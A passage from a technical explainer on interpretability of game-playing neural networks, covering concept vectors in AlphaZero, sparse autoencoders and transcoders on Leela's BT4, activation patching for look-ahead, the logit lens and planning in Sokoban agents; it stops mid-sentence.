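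The method also assumes that one concept explains the whole plan. The line after 21.Qd2 lasts twelve moves and includes a quiet queen move, a pawn sacrifice and a knight sacrifice, so it could involve several concepts. A single vector fitted to such a line might mix them, which could be why the discovered concept is linked to both space and recapture. Schut and colleagues leave plans with several concepts to future work.

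Finally, nobody has shown that the vector causes AlphaZero to play 9.Bg5. Schut treats finding a concept and verifying that it influences the model's behaviour as separate stages of research. The student test does not complete the second stage, because it trains the student on moves and never changes the teacher's activations.

The most direct experiment would be to subtract the vector from AlphaZero's activations in the position before move 9. If the policy head gives 9.Bg5 a higher probability than 9.Be3 partly because of the vector, the subtraction should lower the probability of 9.Bg5 relative to that of 9.Be3. Subtracting random vectors with the same number of nonzero weights, or vectors for other discovered concepts, should have a smaller effect. The researcher would then repeat the experiment on prototypes not used to fit the vector.

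If the preference comes from search, the intervention should be made on a position later in the line. The two versions of the queen sacrifice suit this almost ideally, because the positions after 13.hxg4 differ only in the square of one black pawn and have opposite evaluations. A researcher could run the network on both positions and, at layer 19, replace the h7 version's component along the vector with the h6 version's. If the value head then rates the losing position much higher, the vector carries information that makes the sacrifice look sound. If copying the whole layer raises the rating but copying only this component does not, the network represents the difference elsewhere in the layer. The experiment would not work with a vector from layer 23, which is in the policy head, because the value head does not take the policy head's activations as input.

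Outsiders can't run either experiment on AlphaZero, but DeepMind has published the prototype positions it gave to the grandmasters, and outsiders can run those through Leela Chess Zero. The vectors won't transfer to a network with different weights, so researchers would have to find new ones. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela, using a dictionary of features instead of a separate vector for each plan.

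## Breaking the network's computation into features

Schut and colleagues had to fit a new vector for every plan they studied. Researchers can instead learn one dictionary of features for a whole layer, without using labels or choosing a plan first. They then check which features are active in the position with the surprising move.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features:

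x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each d is a fixed direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active in the position, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths from the activations:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x̂ is the reconstructed sum, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

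The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionary usually has 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has activations.

As an invented example, take a layer with only two activations and a dictionary of three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Attacked rook | (1, 0) |
| Exposed king | (0, 1) |
| Rook pinned to its king | (0.6, 0.8) |

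If a position produces x = (3, 4), the dictionary can reproduce it exactly as either 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third, the pin feature. With λ = 0.2, the penalties are 1.4 and 1.0, so training favours using the pin feature alone. The first activation is not enough on its own to tell an attacked rook from a pinned one, because it is positive in both cases.

The penalty also causes shrinkage. Lowering the pin feature's activation from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the autoencoder slightly underestimates the activation. The autoencoder also uses one feature rather than two because of the loss, and the network itself may still represent the attack and the exposed king separately.

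### Checking dictionaries against the board

A language model's dictionary is hard to grade because nobody has a complete list of the features the model ought to contain. For a board game, a program can compute many of the expected features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this to build an early benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained over 500 autoencoders for each of two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves.

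The coverage and board reconstruction scores use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a fact such as a white knight on f3, precision is the share of a feature's activations that occur when the fact is true, and recall is the share of positions where the fact is true in which the feature is active. Coverage averages the F1 scores of the features that best detect each fact. Board reconstruction uses every feature that signals some fact with at least 95% precision to try to rebuild the whole position.

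| Method, on the chess model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction scores were higher than coverage scores because many features represented a configuration of pieces, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3. The gap between the autoencoder and the probes means the dictionary left out information present in the activations.

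The dictionaries did worse on tactics. The best feature for forks had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.68 for a probe, and the best for pins had 0.33, compared with 0.67. Even an untrained network yielded a pin feature with an F1 of 0.25, so the autoencoder found little about pins that the network had gained from training.

Comparisons between types of autoencoder also need care. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of an Othello model, trained eight types at their default settings. Their average number of active features ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so one type could look better than another just because it used more features.

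### A dictionary for good and bad lines

Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* adapted the method to plans. Each example joins the activations for a starting position to those for a later position, on either a good line (+) or a worse one (−). The dictionary has common features c and differentiating features d, and the loss has an extra term:

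Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻

The first sum pushes the common features to be equal on both lines. The second penalises any differentiating feature that is active on both. Poupart also jointly trained a probe to recognise the good line from the d features.

On new positions this probe reached an F1 of only 0.566. A probe on the common features, which should carry no such information, reached 0.537. According to the paper's text, the common features did better, but its table shows the opposite. The autoencoder read one square at a time, which may be too little to reveal a plan. Some features mostly marked the corner square a1. Others had memorised a single line, since they were active on almost every square of its boards and inactive on other boards. Poupart also shows features that seem to respond to rook threats and king safety, but picked these examples by hand.

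### Replacing the layers of a chess transformer

An autoencoder shows what a layer contains, but not how the network computed it. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part processes each square's numbers separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse imitations of both parts in all 15 layers of BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search.

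For the feed-forward part they used a transcoder. It takes the same input x but learns to reproduce the part's *output* y:

z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ)

ŷ = W_d z + b_d

TopK keeps the K largest numbers (here K = 30) and sets the rest to zero, so the loss doesn't need a sparsity penalty. Each feature describes a step in the computation because it responds to a pattern in the input and adds a fixed direction to the output.

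For attention they used units called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each one passes a single number between squares. Its activation on square i is

zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ), summed over all squares j

Aᵢⱼ is the share of square i's attention that goes to square j, and w · xⱼ measures how much of the unit's pattern is on j. If w · xⱼ is 4 for d3, and 0.9 of h7's attention goes to d3, then d3 contributes 3.6 to the activation on h7. A researcher can therefore see which squares the information came from. Lin and colleagues also call these units features.

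Each replacement has 16,384 features, with 30 active per square. The researchers trained the replacements on 800 million squares, equivalent to 12.5 million full positions, from rated human games on the chess site Lichess.

Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, then scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistently they responded to one pattern. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's own feed-forward neurons 2.05. The players did not see the attention features' source squares, which probably lowered the score for those features. They also rated the patterns' complexity, which averaged 2.25 for transcoder features, 2.54 for attention features and 1.45 for neurons, so even the more complex features were fairly simple on average.

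For some features the researchers wrote an explicit rule and measured how well it matched the activations:

| Description of the feature | Rule that a program checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | The player's pawn is on the square | 100% | 100% |
| Bishop movement | The player's bishop can reach the square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Threat along a semi-open file | An enemy rook or queen could check there within two moves, past at most two pieces | 98.3% | 39.5% |
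| Checkmate target | The player's queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Rook or queen lost to a check | A skewer against the player's rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Mating threat by the queen | The enemy queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their rules closely, but the tactical ones are less certain. The rule for the "checkmate target" feature tests only for check, so these figures don't justify that name. Lin and colleagues note that their scoring is strict, because a weak activation on an irrelevant square counts as an error.

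### Building a pathway for one move

With 30 active features per square in each of 30 replacements, one position has up to 57,600 active features. To find those that matter for a particular move, the researchers change the network's activations h by

new h = h + α · a · d

where a is the feature's activation, d is the direction it adds and α = −1 removes it. They run the rest of BT4 as usual and record the change in the move's probability. In their main example they keep the 200 features with the largest effects.

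Next, for each pair of these features from different layers, they remove the earlier one and measure how much the later one's activation changes. They link the two if the change exceeds 10% of the original activation. Finally, they group related features by hand. The resulting graph, which they call a reasoning pathway, leads from the pieces on the board to the move.

The sparse replacements supply the features, but their effects on the move are measured in BT4 itself. Errors in the replacements therefore can't create a false effect, although they can hide a feature that belongs in the graph. Removing one feature at a time also underestimates the effects of features that can substitute for each other, just as occlusion underestimates the effects of redundant stones.

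Two candidate moves in the same position usually depend on different features. The top 100 features for BT4's first and second choices overlapped by 7% on average, and by only 1.6% when the network scored the first much higher. This is partly because BT4's policy head scores a move from its starting and destination squares. A pathway for a surprising move is therefore most useful when compared with the pathway for the natural alternative, since the network ranks the two moves against each other.

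### A missed mate in one

The main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for the pawn capture fxg7+ and 26.1% for the queen move Qxd7.

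Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers blocked that connection in all three, the probability of Qxh7+ fell only to 23.4%. Subtracting the features at double strength (α = −2) reduced it to 0.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that several layers carry copies of the same information, and the similarity of the three output directions (cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97) supports this. But subtracting a feature at double strength also adds the opposite signal. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to the bishop.

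Their test of the rook is more convincing. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, so that the network's activations represented the pawn as defended, and the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. Later features for a queen attack on h7 dropped to zero, and the "checkmate target" feature weakened by 31.5%. The network itself had produced the copied value in the same position, and the effect is what one would expect from the rules of chess.

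The third experiment concerns White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Taking it off the board raised the probability of Qxh7+ to 91.7%. Leaving it there but removing the own-pawn feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%, so this one feature accounts for nearly all of the pawn's effect. The scores behind the probabilities show that much of the increase came from the other candidates getting worse:

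| Move | Original score | Score without the feature | Original probability | Probability without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

If only the score of Qxh7+ had changed, its probability would have reached about 64%.

Lin and colleagues explain the missed mate as an overvaluation of defence. The pawn protects the queen on h3 and shelters the king, which they think biases the network towards cautious moves. They support this with two further interventions. Subtracting a queen-exchange feature at double strength raised Qxh7+ by 3.62%, and copying a rook-threat feature onto g7 lowered fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%. Both changes are in the predicted direction but tiny compared with the effect of the pawn feature. The experiments trace the mistake to one feature on one square,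 but they don't establish why that feature has such a large effect.

### A sacrifice that a strong player might miss

A mate in one is useful for checking the method because everyone agrees on the answer, but it is not a strategic innovation. A knight sacrifice in a complicated middlegame comes closer. The sacrifice, Ne5, is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives it 42.7%, more than any other move. According to Lin and colleagues, even their annotator rated above 2100 might prefer a natural developing move such as Bg2.

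The pathway for Ne5 includes several reasons for the move. Ne5 opens the d-file for the rook on d1, prepares a later queen check on f7, helps White develop the bishop to g2, and takes the knight off the diagonal of Black's bishop on b7. The pathway also includes Black's likely reply, Qe7. The researchers point out that it does not explicitly represent the coordination of the knights on c3.

BT4 may have chosen the sacrifice without using that idea, or the replacements may have failed to capture it, and the pathway alone doesn't show which. The researchers noticed the gap only because they already understood the position. If the missing idea were unknown to people, nobody would know to look for it. A club player could name every consideration the researchers did find. It is also unclear how surprising the move is, since the only evidence is one annotator's likely preference. Researchers could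 measure this with a model of human play, such as Maia-3.

### Features in a model of human play

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, looked for features in Maia-3. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of its eight layers, using human blitz games, and obtained 8,192 features. Features from the fourth layer can also help reproduce the output of the fifth.

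To avoid choosing only good examples, the researchers inspected the first 20 features from each layer, since the features are in arbitrary order. Their captions describe 38 of these. One marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, another an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank, and a third a square from which a knight could give check. Many features made sense only once the researchers saw which square activated them.

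The captions label six of the 38 features "not interpretable". Two features are nearly duplicates, both marking squares that each side's pawns control. A few combine seemingly unrelated things, such as queenside castling and a confrontation between pawns on f6 and g7. Monroe and colleagues describe the features as highly interpretable, which seems fair for most of the sample. But the descriptions come from the positions that activate each feature most strongly, without figures for precision and recall or tests of whether the features affect Maia-3's moves. Since Maia-3 predicts what people play, its features are better suited to describing familiar chess than to finding engine strategies that go beyond it.

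### An agent with a known rule

Nobody knows the full set of features that a dictionary should recover from a chess network. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a game simple enough to avoid this problem. An agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and sees only whether the game accepts each move. For instance, triangles go into bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second. The trained agent usually tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its first move.

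The researchers selected features with at least 80% precision for a concept. At least one of these was active in 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket. But when at least one was active, the concept was present only 72.2% of the time for shapes and 51.3% for buckets, because each feature added its own false alarms. One feature was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing a rule.

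These results are weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than they seem, because the chosen shape and bucket are the agent's own action, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict that action. They did not measure whether any feature represents the active rule, or test whether changing a feature makes the agent switch rules.

### How a decomposition can fail

In feature splitting, the dictionary divides one idea among several narrower features. The usual sign is high precision with low recall. In BT4's last layer, a feature that marks the starting square of the predicted move is right 88.0% of the time but covers only 1.7% of the cases. Other features presumably cover the rest. A researcher who removes one of these features and sees no change in the move might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the idea. In a related failure, absorption, a broad feature stays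 inactive wherever a narrower one applies.

Redundancy across layers has the same effect on experiments, as with the bishop on d3. The signs of it are that features in different layers have similar output directions, and that removing them together has a much larger effect than removing any one of them.

Some features have no clear description. Lin and colleagues mention dense features, which are active in a large share of positions, and suggest that they may be hard to describe because of the network itself, errors in the replacement, or the limits of human understanding. An uninterpretable feature is therefore a poor candidate for a new idea unless it also raises the probability of sound, surprising moves.

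Reconstruction error is the most serious failure for this purpose. The replacements for BT4 explain more than 60% of the variance in each part's output, with the lowest values for attention in the middle layers, so up to 40% could be missing in the worst cases. The missing part could include what makes an unusual move work, though it matters little if it is only noise. To check, researchers can substitute each replacement's output for the real one and run the network again. If the surprising move loses most of its probability while ordinary moves keep theirs, the features leave out something the move depends on.

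### Ideas that human games rarely contain

A dictionary trained on human games may have no feature for a strategic innovation that people rarely play. Lin and colleagues trained their dictionaries for BT4 on human games, although BT4 itself learned from self-play. Monroe and colleagues also used human games for their Maia-3 dictionaries, as did Jiao and colleagues for Maia-2, whose features they compared with 93 labelled chess concepts. None of these studies tests whether such features are missing, so the concern is only an inference from how the training works.

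The loss is an average over the training positions, so representing a common pattern lowers it far more than representing a rare one. If an idea is relevant in one position in 100,000, the 12.5 million positions used to train the BT4 dictionaries contain about 125 examples of it. Because the number of features is limited, training will usually use them for more frequent patterns.

The dictionary may also represent a rare combination only by its parts. In the invented example, if pins were too rare to have their own feature, the dictionary would represent the position as an attacked rook and an exposed king. For a move like Move 37, it might have features for the familiar parts but none for their combination.

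The problem may be less severe than it sounds, because an idea can be relevant in a human game even if nobody plays it. BT4 also evaluates unplayed moves, so its activations may contain the idea. Human games are more likely to lack the positions that arise several moves into an unfamiliar plan. Training the dictionary on self-play games would help, and Poupart used games between engines. Researchers could also give extra weight to positions where BT4's top move has a very low probability under Maia-3. If the old dictionary reconstructs activations from those positions less accurately than from ordinary positions of similar complexity, that would support the inference.

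### The case for using neurons instead

All these methods are based on the assumption that the network's own neurons are poor units of analysis. A neuron here is a hidden unit inside the feed-forward part, not one of the 1,024 numbers that represent a square between layers. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

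*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, disputed this. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped build the original case for superposition and now thinks the field misread its main examples. After ordinary improvements to Inception v1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata argues that a neuron usually starts with one job and then develops related ones. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, about 90% of cases had one main job and only 2–4% remained unexplained.

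*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Two studies from November 2026 provide firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Another model could use a short description of a neuron to predict whether it would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. They still found some neurons with several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what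 neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron had unrelated triggers but made the same contribution for each, adding the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

This distinction weakens the chess evidence against neurons. The players who gave BT4's neurons 2.05 out of 5 judged them only by where they were active. A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns would score badly on that test, even if those patterns all make the same move better. But the evidence for readable neurons comes from image and language models, and nobody has shown that it applies to chess or Go.

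Neurons would have two advantages in a search for innovations. Their contributions add up exactly to the feed-forward part's output, apart from a constant, so there is no reconstruction error. They also come from the network's own training, so an idea can't be missing just because people rarely play it. But they leave out attention, which carried the information about both the bishop and the rook in the mate-in-one position. For now, sparse features have the better record in chess, because interventions on them have changed BT4's moves in predictable ways. A fair comparison would repeat the g2 experiment with neurons, removing those that respond to the pawn. It would measure how many must be removed to bring Qxh7+ to about 90% and test whether players can describe what those neurons do.

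## Tracing an unexpected move through the layers

A network may sacrifice a knight because the sacrifice allows a rook move two turns later. If so, its activations for the present position should contain information about that rook move. Representing future moves within a single pass, without tree search, is called look-ahead. Researchers tracing an unexpected move should test for look-ahead early, because if the move depends on future moves, the relevant information may be on squares that look unimportant now.

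In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a Leela transformer with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14), 768 numbers per square and 24 attention heads per layer. Its policy head, like BT4's, scores each move using only the move's starting and destination squares. The researchers guessed that earlier layers similarly store future moves on the squares involved.

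### Choosing puzzles and corrupted positions

In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third in the line.

A network can solve many puzzles without look-ahead, for instance by favouring any move that resembles a knight fork. To remove such puzzles, Jenner and colleagues used a weak network with only 390,000 weights. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those where the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the main network gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed. Filtering increased the share of puzzles in which the opponent immediately captures a sacrificed piece.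 The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

Activation patching also needs a corrupted position, which differs from the puzzle in one detail that spoils the solution. The researchers generated candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if the main network's probability for the original solution fell below 10% while the weak network's log-odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The change therefore spoils the solution in a way that the weak network mostly does not detect.

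### Patching one square at a time

The researchers run the network on both positions and store the activations. They then run it on the original position again, but in one layer they replace the 768 numbers for one square with those from the corrupted run. The later layers then run on the altered activations. If this makes the network less likely to choose the solution, the replaced numbers contained information the network was using to find it. Testing every square in every layer takes 960 runs per puzzle.

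They measure the effect as the drop in the solution's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands caused an average drop of 1.88. A move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the drop takes it to −1.88. Converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / 7.55 = 13%

The same drop of 1.88 in log-odds would take a move from 90% to 58%, so it does not correspond to a fixed loss of probability. It always divides the odds by about 6.6, which makes such cases comparable.

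For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among all squares other than the corrupted one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. It averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The important square changed with depth. In early layers it was the corrupted square, in middle layers the landing square of the third move, and in late layers the landing square of the first move, where the policy head reads that move's score.

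In the example, these results mean that the activations on h4 help determine whether the network chooses to move the knight to g6. But h4 could matter because of something already on the board, such as the open line the rook will travel along. Patching alone doesn't show that the activations there represent a future rook move.

### One attention entry and a probe for the third move

Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from each other square. When the researchers patched one head at a time, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

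Setting this single entry to zero lowered the log-odds of the solution by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The drop is large for such a small intervention, but in most puzzles the entry was either less important or had a substitute.

Another experiment tested whether the network uses the consequences of the third move. The researchers had found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, the log-odds of the solution fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or the same heads on a random square, had little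 effect. The important information travels along the lines the piece would control after moving, so it is less likely that the square matters only because of what is already there.

Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square. If t is the first move's landing square and h are the activations, the probe gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where U and V are learned tables of weights, and a softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time.

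A probe on a network with random weights reached 15% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for guessing evenly among the 64 squares. The third moves of tactical puzzles probably land on some kinds of square, such as those near a king, more often than others, and a probe can exploit this without a trained network. Most of the 92% accuracy still depends on the trained network.

The evidence for look-ahead is weaker when the opponent replies on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, most effects were smaller, and zeroing the single entry in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others. The clearest evidence therefore comes from sacrifices that the opponent accepts immediately, but many strategic innovations are less forcing.

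### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted puzzles by where the moves land. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in 123 all three land on different squares.

The results depended strongly on the pattern. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233. Head L12H12 mattered most for the pattern 112 and for lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines. Probe accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

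AlphaZero's 9.Bg5 illustrates what that limit could mean for a strategic innovation. The queen sacrifice 13.hxg4 is the ninth move in the sequence that starts with 9.Bg5, counting both players' moves. AlphaZero is a different network, but if it has a similar limit, a single pass at move 9 would not represent the sacrifice, and the preference for 9.Bg5 would have to come from search or from a general pattern learned in training.

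Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of about 50% each. These moves start two different lines, A and B. Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line per puzzle. Patching the landing square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. The network therefore seems to represent both lines in the same pass and to use their later moves when choosing between them. However, Cruz cautions that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

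### Ladders in Go and plans in Sokoban

A ladder in Go is an example of a long sequence that a network can judge correctly without representing its moves. The attacker threatens to capture a group with every move, the defender extends the group by one stone each time, and the stones form a staircase across the board. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path.

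Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied ladders in Leela Zero, which has 40 layers of 256 channels, each with one number per point of the board. On 50 pairs of boards, the move that continues the ladder had a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du patched activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and expressed the effect as a share of the difference in log probability:

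effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 produced 79.9% of the full effect, equivalent to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next best channel produced 15.7% of the full effect.

Information in this network spreads at most two points per layer. In Du's example board, a breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth layer, and channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards by layer 4. The network therefore had little opportunity to play out the ladder stone by stone. Du found channels whose activations resembled this process, but they had no causal role in the move. Channel 118 also responded nearly the same way after Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics. The boards contained only simple breakers. Channel 118 covers one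 of the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the other directions appear to have similar channels.

A move's usefulness much later in the game is weak evidence that the network looked ahead. Move 37 proved useful about a hundred moves later, but AlphaGo's networks didn't need to represent any of those moves to value a stone in that area.

The most complete evidence for an internal plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes, and altering these routes steered the agent. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in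 *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels of a similar network store the routes. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take a different, chosen action in 88.1% of cases. Erasing the information that 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The main findings held in four more networks. The chess experiments disturb information about a line the network already prefers, whereas the Sokoban researchers could insert a new plan and watch the agent follow it. Sokoban also has no opponent, and its network processes each position repeatedly, so it has more time to revise a route.

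### Reading the preferred move at every layer

The logit lens requires only the position, whereas patching requires a researcher to know which future moves to test. The lens sends the activations of an intermediate layer through the network's own policy head to see which move would come out if the computation ended there. Du used a version of it on Leela Zero and found that the best moves already stood out around layer 10, but the output as a whole did not resemble the final policy until after layer 30.

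Leela's chess transformer needs an adapted lens. In many transformers, each layer adds its result to a running total, which researchers can send to the output at any point. This network also rescales the total after every addition:

h′ = Norm(αh + attention(h))

next h = Norm(αh′ + feed-forward(h′))

where α is about 2.34. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, revised in November 2026, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a layer by setting the attention and feed-forward results of all later layers to zero while keeping the rescaling. The policy head then receives activations for all 64 squares in roughly the form it expects. The researchers also removed the constants that later rescaling steps add. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

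To check that these readings are meaningful, they had the layers play one another. Most of the playing strength appeared in the last few layers. The Elo rating rose from 609 for layer 0 to 993 for layer 5, stayed almost flat until layer 10, then climbed to 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

The table shows the lens reading of the winning move in two of their puzzles, both with Black to play. In one, a bishop sacrifice on h2 wins material. In the other, a queen capture on f1 leads to mate in two.

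| Layer | Bishop sacrifice on h2 | Queen capture on f1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 45.7% |
| 6 | 14.6% | 47.9% |
| 11 | 23.2% | 60.3% |
| 12 | 51.2% | 88.3% |
| 13 | 67.0% | 30.6% |
| Output | 92.9% | 5.8% |

In most of the first six layers, the network ranks a simple capture above the bishop sacrifice, which takes the lead only at layer 12. When a network plays an unexpected move, tracking the move's rank by layer in this way shows which layers to patch first. The queen capture, by contrast, leads by a wide margin at layer 12, but the network's final output gives 37.0% to a quiet queen move that leaves Black losing.

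### Winning moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

They then assembled a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the line was under way. The correct first move was usually a check or a capture, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's preferred move. A researcher who compares the two heads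 when choosing a move to study would notice this conflict.

Some of these "solutions" may be luck, because the lens reads out a move at every layer, giving many chances for a correct one, and early layers favour captures. The queen capture on f1 already had a probability of 45.7% after layer 0, surely too early for the network to have found the mate. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

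The results resembled those for solved puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves. In the mate-in-two example, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

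The most informative test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13. The researchers cut attention entries and counted how often the move lost its lead there:

| Entries cut | Correct move lost its lead |
|---|---|
| Third-to-first-move entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The same entry in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
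| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the intermediate solution in a good share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher, because the information may also travel by other routes. But the test doesn't show that the network calculated most of the forgotten solutions. Some may come from a general preference for captures and checks.

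In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move often still ranked first near the end of the network. It did so in 43.7% of them after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. Only the last feed-forward step remained, and after it the correct move ranked first in none of them, by definition. The final attention step seems to have restored the correct move to first place in many puzzles just before the feed-forward step displaced it.

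### Testing whether a preference for safety removes them

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured what each layer favours with concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. For a concept c, the preference of a layer is

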